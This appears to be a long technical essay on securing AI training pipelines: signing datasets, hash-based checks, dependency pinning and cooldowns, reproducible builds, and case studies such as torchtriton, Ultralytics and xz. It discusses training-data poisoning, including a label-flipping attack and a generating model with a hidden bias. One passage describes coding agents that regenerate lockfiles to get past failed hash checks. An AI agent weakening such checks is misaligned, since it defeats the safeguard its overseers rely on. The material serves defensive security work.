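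The experiment is also less alarming than the figure of 48 makes it sound, because the training set contained only about 182 trucks, so the attack mislabelled more than a quarter of them. Dahme, a partner at a venture capital firm, concludes that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defence, but his comparison of controls shows that checking each class's accuracy would also catch the changed labels. Checking accuracy this way takes little effort and would work even if the labels were wrong before anyone signed them. It wouldn't find a backdoor, so a team has good reason to use both cryptographic and accuracy checks.

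The timing of the check matters too. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, verifies data as it reaches the GPU. To cope with shuffled data, it uses a lattice hash instead of a Merkle tree. Sentry hashes each record, treats the result as a row of small numbers, and adds the rows together, dropping anything that overflows:

digest = Σ h(record) mod q

Here h is an ordinary hash function and q is the value at which each number wraps around to zero. The order of addition doesn't affect a sum, so the total is the same however the training program shuffles the records. For the same reason, the check can't detect the attack in which someone puts genuine examples in a harmful order.

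The total is complete only after the last batch, so Sentry can't detect a changed record until the model has already trained on it. The team would then have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Gan and Ghodsi describe the digest as a hash of the raw data, such as an image's pixel values, and don't say whether it includes the label. If the digest leaves out the label, it wouldn't detect Dahme's attack. A team can avoid both problems by checking every record and its label against the signed list of hashes before training on it.

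### When the signer is the problem

Carlini and colleagues assume that everyone who maintains, collects or downloads a dataset is honest. But a dishonest maintainer can sign poisoned data, and so can anyone who takes over an honest maintainer's account.

Convenient signing tools may make such a takeover more useful to the attacker. *Case Study* (2025), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. When someone uploads a model, the hub automatically signs it with that user's identity. The user doesn't have to do anything extra, so an attacker who has logged in as the user can also upload a model and have it signed with the user's identity.

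A transparency log helps against a publisher who gives different data to different people. Suppose a publisher sends clean data to reviewers and poisoned data to the example team, and signs both. Without a log, neither group would have reason to suspect that the other received different data. If both signatures are in a public log, anyone who looks can find two different roots for the same release. Google (2025) claims that logging makes this attack impossible for signed models, but that holds only if users reject unlogged signatures and somebody compares the entries. Carlini and colleagues propose a similar log for datasets, modelled on the public logs that record website certificates.

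If the publisher sends everyone the same poisoned data, the log contains one ordinary entry and nobody has anything to compare.

### Synthetic data and data that keeps changing

Signing synthetic training data, meaning examples written by another model, does not stop poisoning that comes from the generating model itself. Suppose that model has a hidden preference for one company, and some of its documents reflect it. If the team that ran the model signs those documents in good faith, every later check will succeed, because nobody has altered the documents since they were signed.

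Signing can still make the clean-up easier if the metadata in each leaf records which model wrote the document, preferably with a hash of that model. When someone discovers a flaw in the model, teams can find the documents it wrote and train again without them. But they may not be able to trace what that model was itself built from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the information attached to 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named the model they were based on, while only 7.1% named any training dataset. When a model names no dataset, a downloader wouldn't know which dataset's signature to check.

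A constantly changing source, such as a news feed or the logs of a deployed agent, has no final version to sign. The publisher can sign it in daily pieces or keep updating one large hash tree. Updating the tree takes little computation. To replace one document among 2 million, the publisher hashes the new document and recalculates the 21 hashes above it. With a lattice hash, the publisher subtracts the old record's value and adds the new one. *ZKPROV* (2025), which proposes a way to prove which dataset a model is linked to without revealing the data, also updates only the parts affected by a change, such as when a hospital adds patient records.

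Signing quickly creates a different problem, as the Wikipedia figures show, because a publisher who signs every hour locks in material that nobody has had time to examine. A team could sign each piece immediately, to protect it in storage, but train only on pieces that are at least a day old and apply any corrections as a new signed version. The delay would help with moderated sources, but for an unmoderated feed it would mainly make the training data older.

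### Tools, mostly for models

Signing tools are available, but their developers built them for models first. In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of an open-source signing library, made with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer as part of the Open Source Security Foundation. The library works with Sigstore or traditional keys, and Google listed dataset signing as a future goal.

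The format became a specification two months later. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a release with its hash. One signature covers the whole list, which may include datasets as well as model weights and settings. The list has an optional section for notes, where the developers plan to add information such as the sources of the training data. Because the signature is in its own file, a publisher can sign an existing dataset without repackaging it. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing in Python, presented the extension of signing from models to datasets, with all the hashes in one manifest.

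*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attack through altered wrapper code that works when the publisher signs the weights but not the templates and metadata. Signing the entire release, and checking it all when the model runs, would prevent the attack. Open hubs rarely do this, because people treat the templates and metadata as code they're free to edit. A dataset's loading scripts and configuration files need the same protection, since a changed script can relabel or drop records while every data file still matches its hash.

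Adoption is easiest to find among model publishers. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif notes that Sigstore's model signing doesn't cover where the training data came from. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's answers, but the draft isn't an adopted standard.

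Dataset users have some simpler options. Hugging Face keeps each dataset in a Git repository, so a team can request one exact revision instead of the newest. This prevents an unexpected update, but a compromised hub could still send different files unless the team checks their hashes itself. Croissant, a common format for describing datasets, has a field for each file's SHA-256 hash. Neither a revision number nor a hash in a description identifies a signer, so an attacker who can change both the data and the description can make them match. A team can prevent this by copying the hashes into its own signed manifest when it first accepts the data.

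### What signing costs

Hashing would take the example team little time. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6-gigabyte model on a conventional processor, depending on the hash function. At their slowest rate, the team's 2 terabytes would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours, or 12 to 24 minutes for the team's data. They also say that a single 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes, which is closer to the slower rate. These are estimates for models rather than measurements on large datasets, but they all put a single check at between several minutes and a couple of hours. The team can also split the records between processors, though disk speed will probably then limit how fast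 it can hash them.

Checking takes more time if the team follows Gan and Ghodsi's advice to check the data every time it uses it, though a GPU can reduce this. In their measurements with batches of 32 examples, checking on a CPU took up 41% of the data-preparation time for a set of images and 76% for a set of short texts, compared with 13% and 5% on a GPU. These percentages don't include the training itself, so the effect on a whole run would be smaller. The datasets were also very small. The image set has 50,000 pictures and takes up about 150 megabytes, so the results are weak evidence of how Sentry would perform on terabytes of data.

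Storing a 64-byte digest and a source label for every record made those two datasets 6.5% and 5% larger. The team's documents average a megabyte each, so digests of that size would add less than 0.01%.

Signing keys take effort to manage but little computing time. A publisher who uses an ordinary private key has to protect it, replace it if it leaks, and tell every user about the replacement. With Sigstore, most of that effort goes into securing the publisher's login instead. The OpenSSF specification supports both approaches, so organisations can keep their existing arrangements. Dahme signs with a newer method designed to resist quantum computers, because a future one could break the signature methods in common use and let someone forge the history of an old dataset.

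Changes to the data probably create the most ongoing work. Spoczynski and Melara observe that a publisher has to hash and sign a model again after every transformation, and the same applies to datasets. If the team extracts plain text from its web pages, filters out poor documents, removes duplicates and converts the rest into tokens, the publisher's signature still covers only the original pages.

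Filtering and removing duplicates are the easy steps, as long as they only delete whole documents. The remaining documents keep their hashes, so the team can build a new tree from the existing leaves without rereading 2 terabytes, and anyone can check that each leaf was in the original list. That check can't detect a malicious filter that deletes selected documents, such as every article critical of a particular company, because every remaining document was in the original list.

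Text extraction and tokenization change every document, so the original hashes no longer match. The team has to hash the new files and sign a provenance attestation that names the input, the output and the program that produced it. Anyone relying on that attestation has to either trust the machine that ran the program or rerun the program on the same input and compare the results. Rerunning works only if the program gives identical output each time and the packages it depends on are the ones the team meant to install.

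## What does pinning dependencies stop, and what does it cost?

A team that pins every package by its hash is exposed to malicious new versions only during a few deliberate updates, instead of at every install. Looser kinds of pinning are easier to maintain but protect less completely, and a large simulation suggests that one of them has almost no security benefit. The main drawbacks of pinning are slower security fixes and the time spent reviewing updates.

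### What each kind of pin lets through

Suppose the team's code needs an invented package called textclean, whose newest version is 1.4.2. If the team specifies a version range, such as 1.4 or later, the installer fetches the newest version that fits. If an attacker then publishes version 1.4.3, an install five minutes later will fetch it.

Pinning a dependency to version 1.4.2 makes the installer ignore 1.4.3, but the installer will still accept any suitable file that the package index offers as 1.4.2. According to Debian's copy of the guide to repeatable installs for pip, Python's standard installer, version pinning relies on the index not to change a package without changing its version number.

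A hash pin also records the file's SHA-256 digest, and the installer stops if a download doesn't match it. The digest has to come from the team's own files. PyPI provides a hash with each download link, but pip's *Secure installs* describes that hash only as a check for corrupted downloads, because the index supplies both the hash and the file.

Textclean probably needs other packages, and an attacker could use any of them, so a full lockfile covers the whole set. If any requirement in the list has a hash, pip requires an exact version and a hash for every package, including indirect dependencies, and fails if it needs a package that isn't listed. *Use "pip install" safely* recommends two more settings. One makes pip fail if somebody has accidentally saved a list without hashes, and the other stops pip from looking for dependencies, since the list should already contain them.

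The same distinction applies to other things the team downloads. Container images have tags, such as "latest", which a publisher can move to a different image, and digests, which permanently identify one image. Release pipelines on GitHub often use ready-made steps, called actions, from other people's repositories. A pipeline can refer to an action by a movable tag or by a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code. A commit hash also fixes the revision of a base model on Hugging Face, as it does for a dataset.

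| What the team records | What it can still receive |
|---|---|
| Package, version range | Any newer version that fits, however recent |
| Package, exact version | Any file the index offers under that version |
| Package, exact version and hash | Only the recorded file, but possibly new versions of its dependencies |
| Lockfile with a hash for every package | Only the recorded files |
| Container image, tag | Whichever image the tag currently points to |
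| Container image, digest | Only the recorded image |
| Pipeline action, tag | Whichever code the tag currently points to |
| Pipeline action, commit hash | Only the recorded code, plus anything that code downloads when it runs |
| Base model, name only | The newest revision |
| Base model, commit hash | Only that revision, if the hub is honest or the team checks the files' hashes |

These pins don't replace each other. If the team pins its base image by digest but installs unpinned packages each time it builds its own image, the packages can still change. If a model's wrapper code is in a separate repository, it needs its own pin. PyPI's administrators traced the March 2026 compromises of two packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, to both projects' use of a movable reference to an action for the security scanner Trivy.

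### Adding a file to an old release

A PyPI release is a set of files under one version number. A package with compiled code usually has a separate file for each operating system, processor type and range of Python versions, along with an archive of the source code. PyPI doesn't let anyone alter an uploaded file, but until July 2026 maintainers could add new files to a release of any age.

An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have targeted teams that had pinned only the version by adding a file to an existing release. Suppose textclean 1.4.2 was three years old and had only a source archive. The attacker could have added a malicious ready-built file, and projects pinned to 1.4.2 would have started to install it, because pip normally prefers ready-built files to source code. A hash pin would have blocked the file, because its hash wasn't on the project's list of accepted hashes.

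PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, after its developers merged the change on July 8. According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), nobody is known to have abused the old behaviour, but the only obstacle was that attackers hadn't noticed the opportunity. The change had stalled since 2024 because some projects added files to existing releases to support new versions of Python. The administrators found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. A broader count in the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found that 1,295 projects had added files of any kind that late over a period of about a year.

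A version pin is still weaker than a hash pin under the new rule, because a release can gain files during its first two weeks and the rule doesn't cover other package indexes. PyPI also advises against relying on the rule yet, because it hasn't formally defined when a release is closed or given installers a way to check.

### The wrong torchtriton

PyTorch, a library that many teams use for training, publishes experimental "nightly" builds on its own package index. In December 2022 these builds needed a package from that index called torchtriton, and somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. PyTorch later explained that pip gave PyPI precedence over the other index, so anyone who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the malicious package. This kind of attack is called dependency confusion.

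The malicious package collected system details and files, including SSH keys, and sent them to an outside server. It did this only when a program imported it, and PyTorch didn't import it by default. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the uploader later claimed that they meant no harm and had deleted the data.

A version pin wouldn't have been a dependable defence, because whoever uploads a fake package also chooses its version number. A hash pin would have stopped the attack for a team that had recorded the genuine file's hash before December 25. But people install nightly builds to get the latest changes, so they have to update their lockfiles often. A team that updated its lockfile on December 27 could have recorded the malicious file's hash as the correct one.

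To be safe during updates, the team also has to tie each package name to a particular index, which uv and some other installers support. PyTorch fixed this by renaming the dependency to pytorch-triton and registering a placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

### Pinning only the direct dependencies

Many projects pin only the packages they name themselves and let those packages choose their own dependencies. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested this practice in npm, the main package manager for JavaScript. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects that use npm, and made a copy of each with every direct dependency pinned. They then worked out what npm would have installed for the originals and the copies on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023.

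They measured exposure by counting floating dependencies, which are links between packages that accept a range of versions. A malicious update could arrive through any of these without anyone approving it. Pinning the direct dependencies lowered the average count only from 432 to 428. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, and its developers could not control the version ranges that the indirect ones used.

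The effect depended on the size of the project. If F is the number of floating dependencies and n is the total number of packages, the fitted model estimates that pinning changes ln(F + 1) by

−0.519 + 0.084 ln n.

For a project with 180 packages, like the example team's, pinning reduces the number of floating dependencies by about 8%, but at 2,000 packages it increases the number by about 13%. According to the paper, the effect changes from a reduction to an increase at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

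Pinning can increase exposure because npm can install several versions of one package side by side. Suppose a project pins a package at 1.2.0 while another of its dependencies needs 1.3.0 or later. Npm installs both, and each copy can bring in its own floating dependencies. Without the pin, one newer copy might have satisfied both requirements.

This result doesn't necessarily apply to the example team. Pip installs only one version of each package, and in such systems He and colleagues expect direct pinning to have little benefit and not to worsen exposure, though it makes conflicts between packages harder to resolve. More importantly, a hash-locked environment pins all 180 packages, leaving no floating dependencies. He and colleagues advise application developers to save a lockfile with their code, as 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample did. Their paper's title refers only to pinning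 direct dependencies.

Other experts rate pinning much more highly. In a 2023 survey by Ladisa and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, 17 specialists and 134 developers ranked it among the three best safeguards for its cost. Pinned dependencies are also one of the 18 practices in OpenSSF's Scorecard, which rates the security of open-source projects, though He and colleagues argue that such ratings shouldn't count pinning at all. For direct pins in npm, the simulation is better evidence than the survey, because it examined what the software would install while the survey collected opinions. The simulation doesn't undermine the case for full lockfiles.

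A lockfile protects only the project that uses it, since npm ignores the lockfiles of a project's dependencies. He and colleagues therefore also simulated a coordinated defence, in which the maintainers of 100 selected packages pin their dependencies and review every update. Without this defence, an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages would affect 1.93% of npm downloads on average. Pinning the direct dependencies of the 100 packages cut that by 30%. Pinning their indirect dependencies too, and passing those pins on to users, cut it by 76%, but this would require a change to npm. Both reductions are optimistic, because the simulation assumes that reviewers act immediately and recognise every malicious update.

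### How much exposure a lockfile removes

Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of a package the team uses, and PyPI removes it 104 minutes later. The team hasn't pinned its packages, and its test servers and cluster jobs install their software 40 times a day in total. If the installs are evenly spaced, one runs every 36 minutes, so at least two fall within the 104 minutes and the team is certain to install the malicious version. If the installs happen at random times, the chance is about 95%.

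If the team installs from a lockfile and updates it once a week at a random time, the chance that the update falls within the 104 minutes is about 1% (104 of the week's 10,080 minutes). The other installs that week don't change this chance, because they all use the files recorded in the lockfile.

Pinning helps less the longer a malicious version stays up. A team that updates weekly has a 14% chance of installing a version that is up for 24 hours, and a 71% chance if it is up for five days, roughly the period in which people could install the fake torchtriton. Repeated attacks also raise the risk. If attackers publish ten malicious versions of the team's packages in a year, each for 104 minutes, the team has about a 10% chance of installing at least one.

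PyPI often removes malware quickly. It received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Those times exclude the period before somebody reported the malware, so a malicious package may have been available for much longer.

If the weekly update records a malicious version, new downloads fail once PyPI deletes the file, which at least alerts the team. A container image or local cache that already holds the file will keep working without warning.

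### Waiting before an update

A cooldown reduces the remaining risk by refusing any version published less than a set number of days ago. The rule applies whenever the lockfile is updated, so with a seven-day cooldown, the weekly update can't pick up a malicious version that PyPI removes within a week.

William Woodruff popularised dependency cooldowns in November 2025 after examining ten prominent attacks, according to *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026). Eight were discovered less than a week after they began, and a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one of the ten. Woodruff estimated that cooldowns reduce exposure by 80% to 90%, but ten attacks are a small sample for that estimate. Even if he had picked them at random, eight out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

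Package managers have since made cooldowns easier to use. According to Willison (2026), pip gained a basic version in January 2026 and npm in February, and from April pip users could specify a number of days instead of a fixed date. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has had the option since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted it by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common setting, and none of the adopters had dropped it entirely. The study measured adoption, so it can't establish whether cooldowns prevented any attacks.

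Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* reports that GitHub later made three days the default wait, because most attacks are over by then and a longer wait would delay ordinary updates. Three days wouldn't have been long enough to avoid the torchtriton attack, which PyTorch discovered after about five days. A seven-day wait would have been, but a team that waits a week for every update can't use nightly builds as intended.

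Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that somebody has to install a new version first, and that cooldowns turn everyone who hasn't set one into an unpaid tester who gets hacked so that others can be warned. Woodruff replied that early warning actually comes from security companies, which scan new packages and have a financial incentive to find malware quickly. Scanners can examine a file without installing it, so malware could still be discovered even if everyone used a cooldown.

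The reply is only partly convincing. According to an account by Andrej Karpathy, repeated in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, people discovered the March LiteLLM malware because a bug in it crashed a machine that had installed it. The essay *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) adds that past discovery times don't show how long discovery would take if everyone waited. Attackers could also adapt, for example by writing malware that does nothing for its first two weeks. Cooldowns probably work well today, while scanners are active and many people still install new versions immediately, but the 80% to 90% estimate may not hold if cooldowns become widespread.

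Paterson proposes an upload queue instead, in which the package index holds back every new version for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. This would protect people who never set a cooldown, as well as those who bypass one by accident, which can happen in Python when an install command typed outside the project ignores the project's settings. The index could also notify maintainers of each queued release, so that they could spot any they hadn't made. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better, but doubted that developers would give up instant publication. Brockmeier noted that PyPI had announced no plans for a queue as of April 2026.

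### Delayed fixes and review time

Pinning keeps out malicious versions by delaying updates, which also delays security fixes. In He and colleagues' simulation, pinning raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70, and the number of outdated direct dependencies from 6.0 to 8.8. In the simulation, developers never updated a pin by hand. A team that updates every week delays a fix by three and a half days on average, and a seven-day cooldown adds another week.

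A cooldown can delay security fixes for too long. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* describes attackers who exploited a flaw called PHP2Shell within hours of its fix, and explains that AI tools have made it easier to work backwards from a fix to an attack. Many teams therefore exempt security fixes from the cooldown, as Dependabot does by default. The exemption gives attackers a reason to disguise malware as a fix, although a public vulnerability report also draws attention to the new version.

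How much a delayed fix matters depends on what the software does. The example team's cluster doesn't serve the public, so many flaws that would be urgent on a website can wait. Flaws in the programs that read the team's web documents are still urgent, because strangers wrote those documents and could use them to exploit the flaws directly.

Review takes up more of the team's time. If each of the 180 packages has a new version once a month, there are about 42 updates a week, and reviewing each for ten minutes takes seven hours. Ten minutes is enough to notice an unexpected release or a new maintainer, but it won't reliably uncover well-hidden malware. Fewer, larger updates reduce the work but delay more fixes.

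Automation can remove the review. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which third-party automation merged 8.17% of Dependabot's proposed updates. If a program accepts every update that passes the project's tests, the pin's only remaining benefit is to delay updates, because tests rarely detect password theft. The team could instead run a private package mirror that serves only approved files. This would also cover install commands that people type outside the project, but someone would still have to approve the files.

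### Coding agents and GPU packages

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, create a newer problem for lockfiles. When a hash check fails, an agent may regenerate the lockfile to get the install working, which replaces the recorded hashes with those of whatever the index now offers. The change can run to thousands of lines, and few reviewers will read them all. Real Python warns that agents also install malicious packages or guess at package names that don't exist, and recommends making them ask before installing packages. Datadog Security Labs says it's difficult to track which library versions an agent uses. Neither source measures how often agents weaken a lockfile.

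The team can make this harder by letting agents propose changes to the lockfile but not approve them. Its test servers and cluster should install only from the approved lockfile and stop if that file doesn't match the project's requirements. An agent that can change those rules could still get around them, so a person should also have to approve changes to the pipeline.

Machine-learning packages are also harder to lock than most. PyTorch has different builds for different versions of NVIDIA's GPU software, and others for machines without a GPU. If the team writes code on laptops, tests it on ordinary servers and trains on the cluster, the same version of PyTorch may have three different hashes. pip accepts several hashes per package for this reason, but the team has to collect the right ones and update them together. A new option in pip 26.2 lets teams check hashes only for the packages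 that have them, which makes mixed projects easier to install but leaves the other packages unprotected.

Some GPU packages are available only as source code, which the team's machine compiles during installation. Installing from source can run any code the package contains, so pip's advice for secure installs is to combine hash checking with a ban on source packages. If the team needs one of these packages, it can follow that advice only by compiling the package once on an isolated machine and recording the hash of the result. Otherwise the recorded hash covers only the source archive. When pip reuses a package it compiled earlier, it still compares the recorded hash with that of the original source, so the check would pass even if a tampered compiler had altered the program that runs on the GPU.

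## What do reproducible builds of the software reveal?

An independent rebuild can reveal that a published program doesn't come from its stated source code, which neither a valid signature nor a matching hash can do. It can expose code that an attacker added while a package was being built or uploaded, but not malicious code already in the source. The method currently works much better for Linux distributions than for Python packages, and it hardly covers the compiled GPU software that most AI training depends on.

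### Rebuilding one package

Suppose the example team's lockfile records the hash of textclean 1.4.2, the invented package. The hash doesn't show how the file was built. Textclean's maintainers keep the source code in a public repository, and their release pipeline turns it into a wheel, the ready-built archive that pip installs. An attacker who controls the pipeline can add ten lines of code to the wheel without touching the repository, so people who review the source will find nothing wrong.

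A second party can fetch the source of version 1.4.2, build it on a different machine and compare the two wheels. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, a study of Python packages, write the principle as

source₁ = source₂ ⇒ build₁(source₁) = build₂(source₂).

If the wheels differ, either the builders started from different sources or one build did something the other didn't. To hide the ten added lines, the attacker would have to compromise both builds in the same way. But this comparison is reliable only if both builders use the same tools and settings, so a mismatch isn't proof of an attack.

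According to *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring reproducibility, members of the Debian community launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015. The project sets out good practice and sends fixes to the developers of other open-source software.

### What has to match

Build tools write details of the build into their output, and the rebuilder has to reproduce every one. Timestamps are a common problem. A Python wheel is a zip archive, which stores a date for each file, so building the same source a minute later can change the hash. Many tools accept a fixed date through the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH setting, which builders often set to the date of the last change to the source.

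File order matters because two disks can list the same folder in different orders, so the packaging tool has to sort the files. Compilers may also record the path of the build folder to help with debugging. Builds in two people's home folders then differ unless both use the same path or remove it. Two versions of a compiler can also turn the same source code into different machine instructions, so the builders need to pin the compiler and every other build tool, just as the team pins its packages.

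A detail as small as file permissions can make thousands of packages unreproducible. In an experiment in *SoK* (2025), a survey of reproducibility in languages such as Python and Ruby, only 12.2% of Python packages were initially reproducible. After the researchers changed pip to set predictable file permissions, 98% were.

Repeating your own build of a package is easier than working out how somebody else built it. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, studied 34,005 packages from four registries, including PyPI and npm. When they built each package twice, the two results were identical for 93% to 100% of packages, depending on the registry. Their builds matched the published files much less often, because they had to work out the original source version, tools and commands from public information.

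Researchers investigated 134 mismatched packages in detail and identified 185 causes. Different versions of build tools or dependencies accounted for 47. In another 66 cases, the project's release pipeline had edited the source or generated extra files, which the standard build commands didn't do. Timestamps accounted for only 18. One package's maintainers had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that turns Python-like code into C. The source didn't pin that version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and generated different C files.

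### Reading a mismatch

Suppose the rebuilt textclean wheel has a different hash from the published one. An investigator uses the program diffoscope to unpack both and compare them file by file, and finds these entries.

| File in the wheel | Published copy | Rebuilt copy |
|---|---|---|
| WHEEL, which names the build tool | setuptools 75.6.0 | setuptools 75.8.0 |
| RECORD, which lists the files' hashes | Hash of WHEEL begins a41f | Hash of WHEEL begins 07c9 |
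| clean.py, the program itself | Hash begins 5985 | Hash begins 5985 |

The program is identical in both wheels. WHEEL differs because the rebuilder used a newer version of setuptools, and RECORD differs only because it contains the hash of WHEEL. The investigator can test this explanation by rebuilding with setuptools 75.6.0. If the wheels then match exactly, the investigation can end.

If clean.py had a different hash, the investigator would compare the two copies line by line. An added line that sends passwords to an unknown server would show that the package was compromised. An extra file in the published wheel is harder to judge, since it may be a harmless product of the release pipeline. The investigator has to look for the step that generated it, and should treat the package as compromised if no such step exists.

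Dietrich and White's tool, daleq4py, can dismiss the simplest cases. It ignores the program's comments and line endings, and the version of a recognised build tool, then compares what remains. It records the rules it applied so that a person can check them.

### Signed, attested and reproduced

A signature on the textclean wheel shows who vouched for it, and a provenance attestation shows which pipeline built it. Both depend on the honesty and security of whoever signed them. A successful rebuild provides independent evidence, because another party has built the wheel from source and got the same result.

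SLSA grades attestations by how hard they are to forge. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Everyone who handled the package |
| L1 | A description of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Whoever supplied the description, because forging it is trivial |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that writes and signs the description | The platform, and anyone who can interfere with a build on it |
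| L3 | A platform that also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from them | The platform's operator, the source code and the dependencies |

At SLSA L2, users can detect changes made after the build. L3 is also meant to prevent tampering during the build. A level applies to only one build, as SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains, so the team's container image could reach L3 while containing 180 packages that have no attestations. SLSA accepts verified reproducible builds as one way to meet its requirements but doesn't require them directly, although *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) describes them as a requirement of SLSA's highest level.

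PyPI's attestations build on Trusted Publishing, a feature that lets a project tell PyPI which automated workflow, in which repository, may upload its releases. The workflow proves its identity at each release and receives a short-lived credential, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent upload password (an API token). *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build both features, explains that Sigstore signs each package with the same identity. Since November 2024, projects that use Trusted Publishing from GitHub with PyPI's standard upload step have received attestations by default, according to PyPI (2024).

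Users who rely on these attestations still have to trust GitHub, the maintainers' accounts and everything the workflow runs. Woodruff, an engineer who worked for Trail of Bits, describes Trusted Publishing as just a form of authentication. The attestations can still help users spot changes. PyPI gives the example of a project whose releases start coming from a different publisher, which may mean somebody has taken it over.

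Some companies consider attestations enough. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), several participants valued provenance but saw little point in getting the same output from two builds. That's reasonable while the build platform is secure. But an attacker who compromises the platform can use it to issue a valid attestation for a malicious package, and rebuilding the package elsewhere would be one of the few ways to detect this.

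Attestations can also help a rebuilder find the right source, but the benefit is small. On PyPI, Solarin and colleagues could verify packages with attestations far more often than packages without them. However, when they hid the attestations from their tool, the share of attested packages it could verify fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Most of the gap between the two groups came from the better build practices of projects that had adopted attestations. No more than 6.6% of packages in any of the four registries had attestations.

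An attestation can also record the wrong source version for rebuilding a package. For version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a testing library, the attestation pointed to the change that started the release workflow. The workflow then made another change to update the version number and built the package from that. Macaron, one of the rebuilding tools Dietrich and White tested, used the source version in the attestation and built version 1.5.1 instead. Macaron's developers have since fixed this.

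### What the Ultralytics attestations showed

In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package. These versions installed software to mine cryptocurrency. The first two, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, had valid attestations. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attestations and the transparency log established that the project's own GitHub workflow had published them. Investigators could therefore rule out a stolen upload token and look for malicious code in the repository or the build. They found that the attacker had tampered with the workflow's cache, which saves files from one run for later runs to use.

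The security company Socket reported that versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 appeared about 36 hours later. This time the attacker used an old API token that the project had never revoked. These versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository.

The attack did not bypass PyPI's provenance signing, although Ultralytics' chief executive said that it appeared to have done so, according to another report by Socket. The attestations for the first two versions correctly identified the official workflow as the publisher. The attacker could upload the later two without attestations because PyPI does not require them.

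Different controls would have helped in each round. In the first, the poisoned cache let one build influence another, which SLSA's L3 requires the platform to prevent. A rebuild from the public repository without that cache should have produced a clean package and exposed the difference. In the second round, anyone who checked for attestations could have noticed that they were missing. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* points out that the lockfile format records attestation data, so a team updating its lockfile could notice when a package that normally has an attestation arrives without one.

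### xz and the choice of source

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, a compression tool found in most Linux distributions. He had been investigating why remote logins to his test machine had become about half a second slower. The attacker had spent roughly two years contributing to the project and had become one of its maintainers.

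The attacker put the backdoor's malicious code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The altered script that unpacked this code and inserted it into the program during a build was only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that maintainers publish with each version. Linux distributions commonly build from that archive instead of the repository.

So "the source" of xz could mean either the release archive or the repository, and the choice would have changed the result of a rebuild. Anyone who rebuilt xz from the release archive would have run the altered script and got the same backdoored program, and the match would have looked reassuring. The repository didn't contain the altered script, so a rebuild from it would have produced a clean program that differed from the published one.

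That difference might not have attracted much attention. Release archives often contain setup files that maintainers generate with their own tools, so they legitimately differ from the repository. To make an unexpected script stand out, the rebuilder also has to regenerate the release archive from the repository and explain each difference. Even this would not have exposed the script if the attacker had also put it in the repository. Reviewers can't easily see what compiled programs, archives and other opaque files contain, so PyPI advises projects not to accept them from contributors.

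Python packages have the same ambiguity. A release's source archive on PyPI can differ from the repository, and Dietrich and White found that the archive's main configuration file is often a rewritten version of the original. If the example team compiles a GPU package from the source archive, it can't tell from two matching builds whether the archive matches the public repository.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

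Rebuilding can also fail to reveal tampering when both builders use the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson described the extreme case in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984. His compiler detects when it is compiling the login program and adds a backdoor. It also detects when it is compiling a new copy of itself, and adds both behaviours to the copy.

The attacker can then delete every trace from the compiler's source code. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the compromised compiler gets another compromised compiler. A hundred people could repeat that build and get identical results, all of them compromised.

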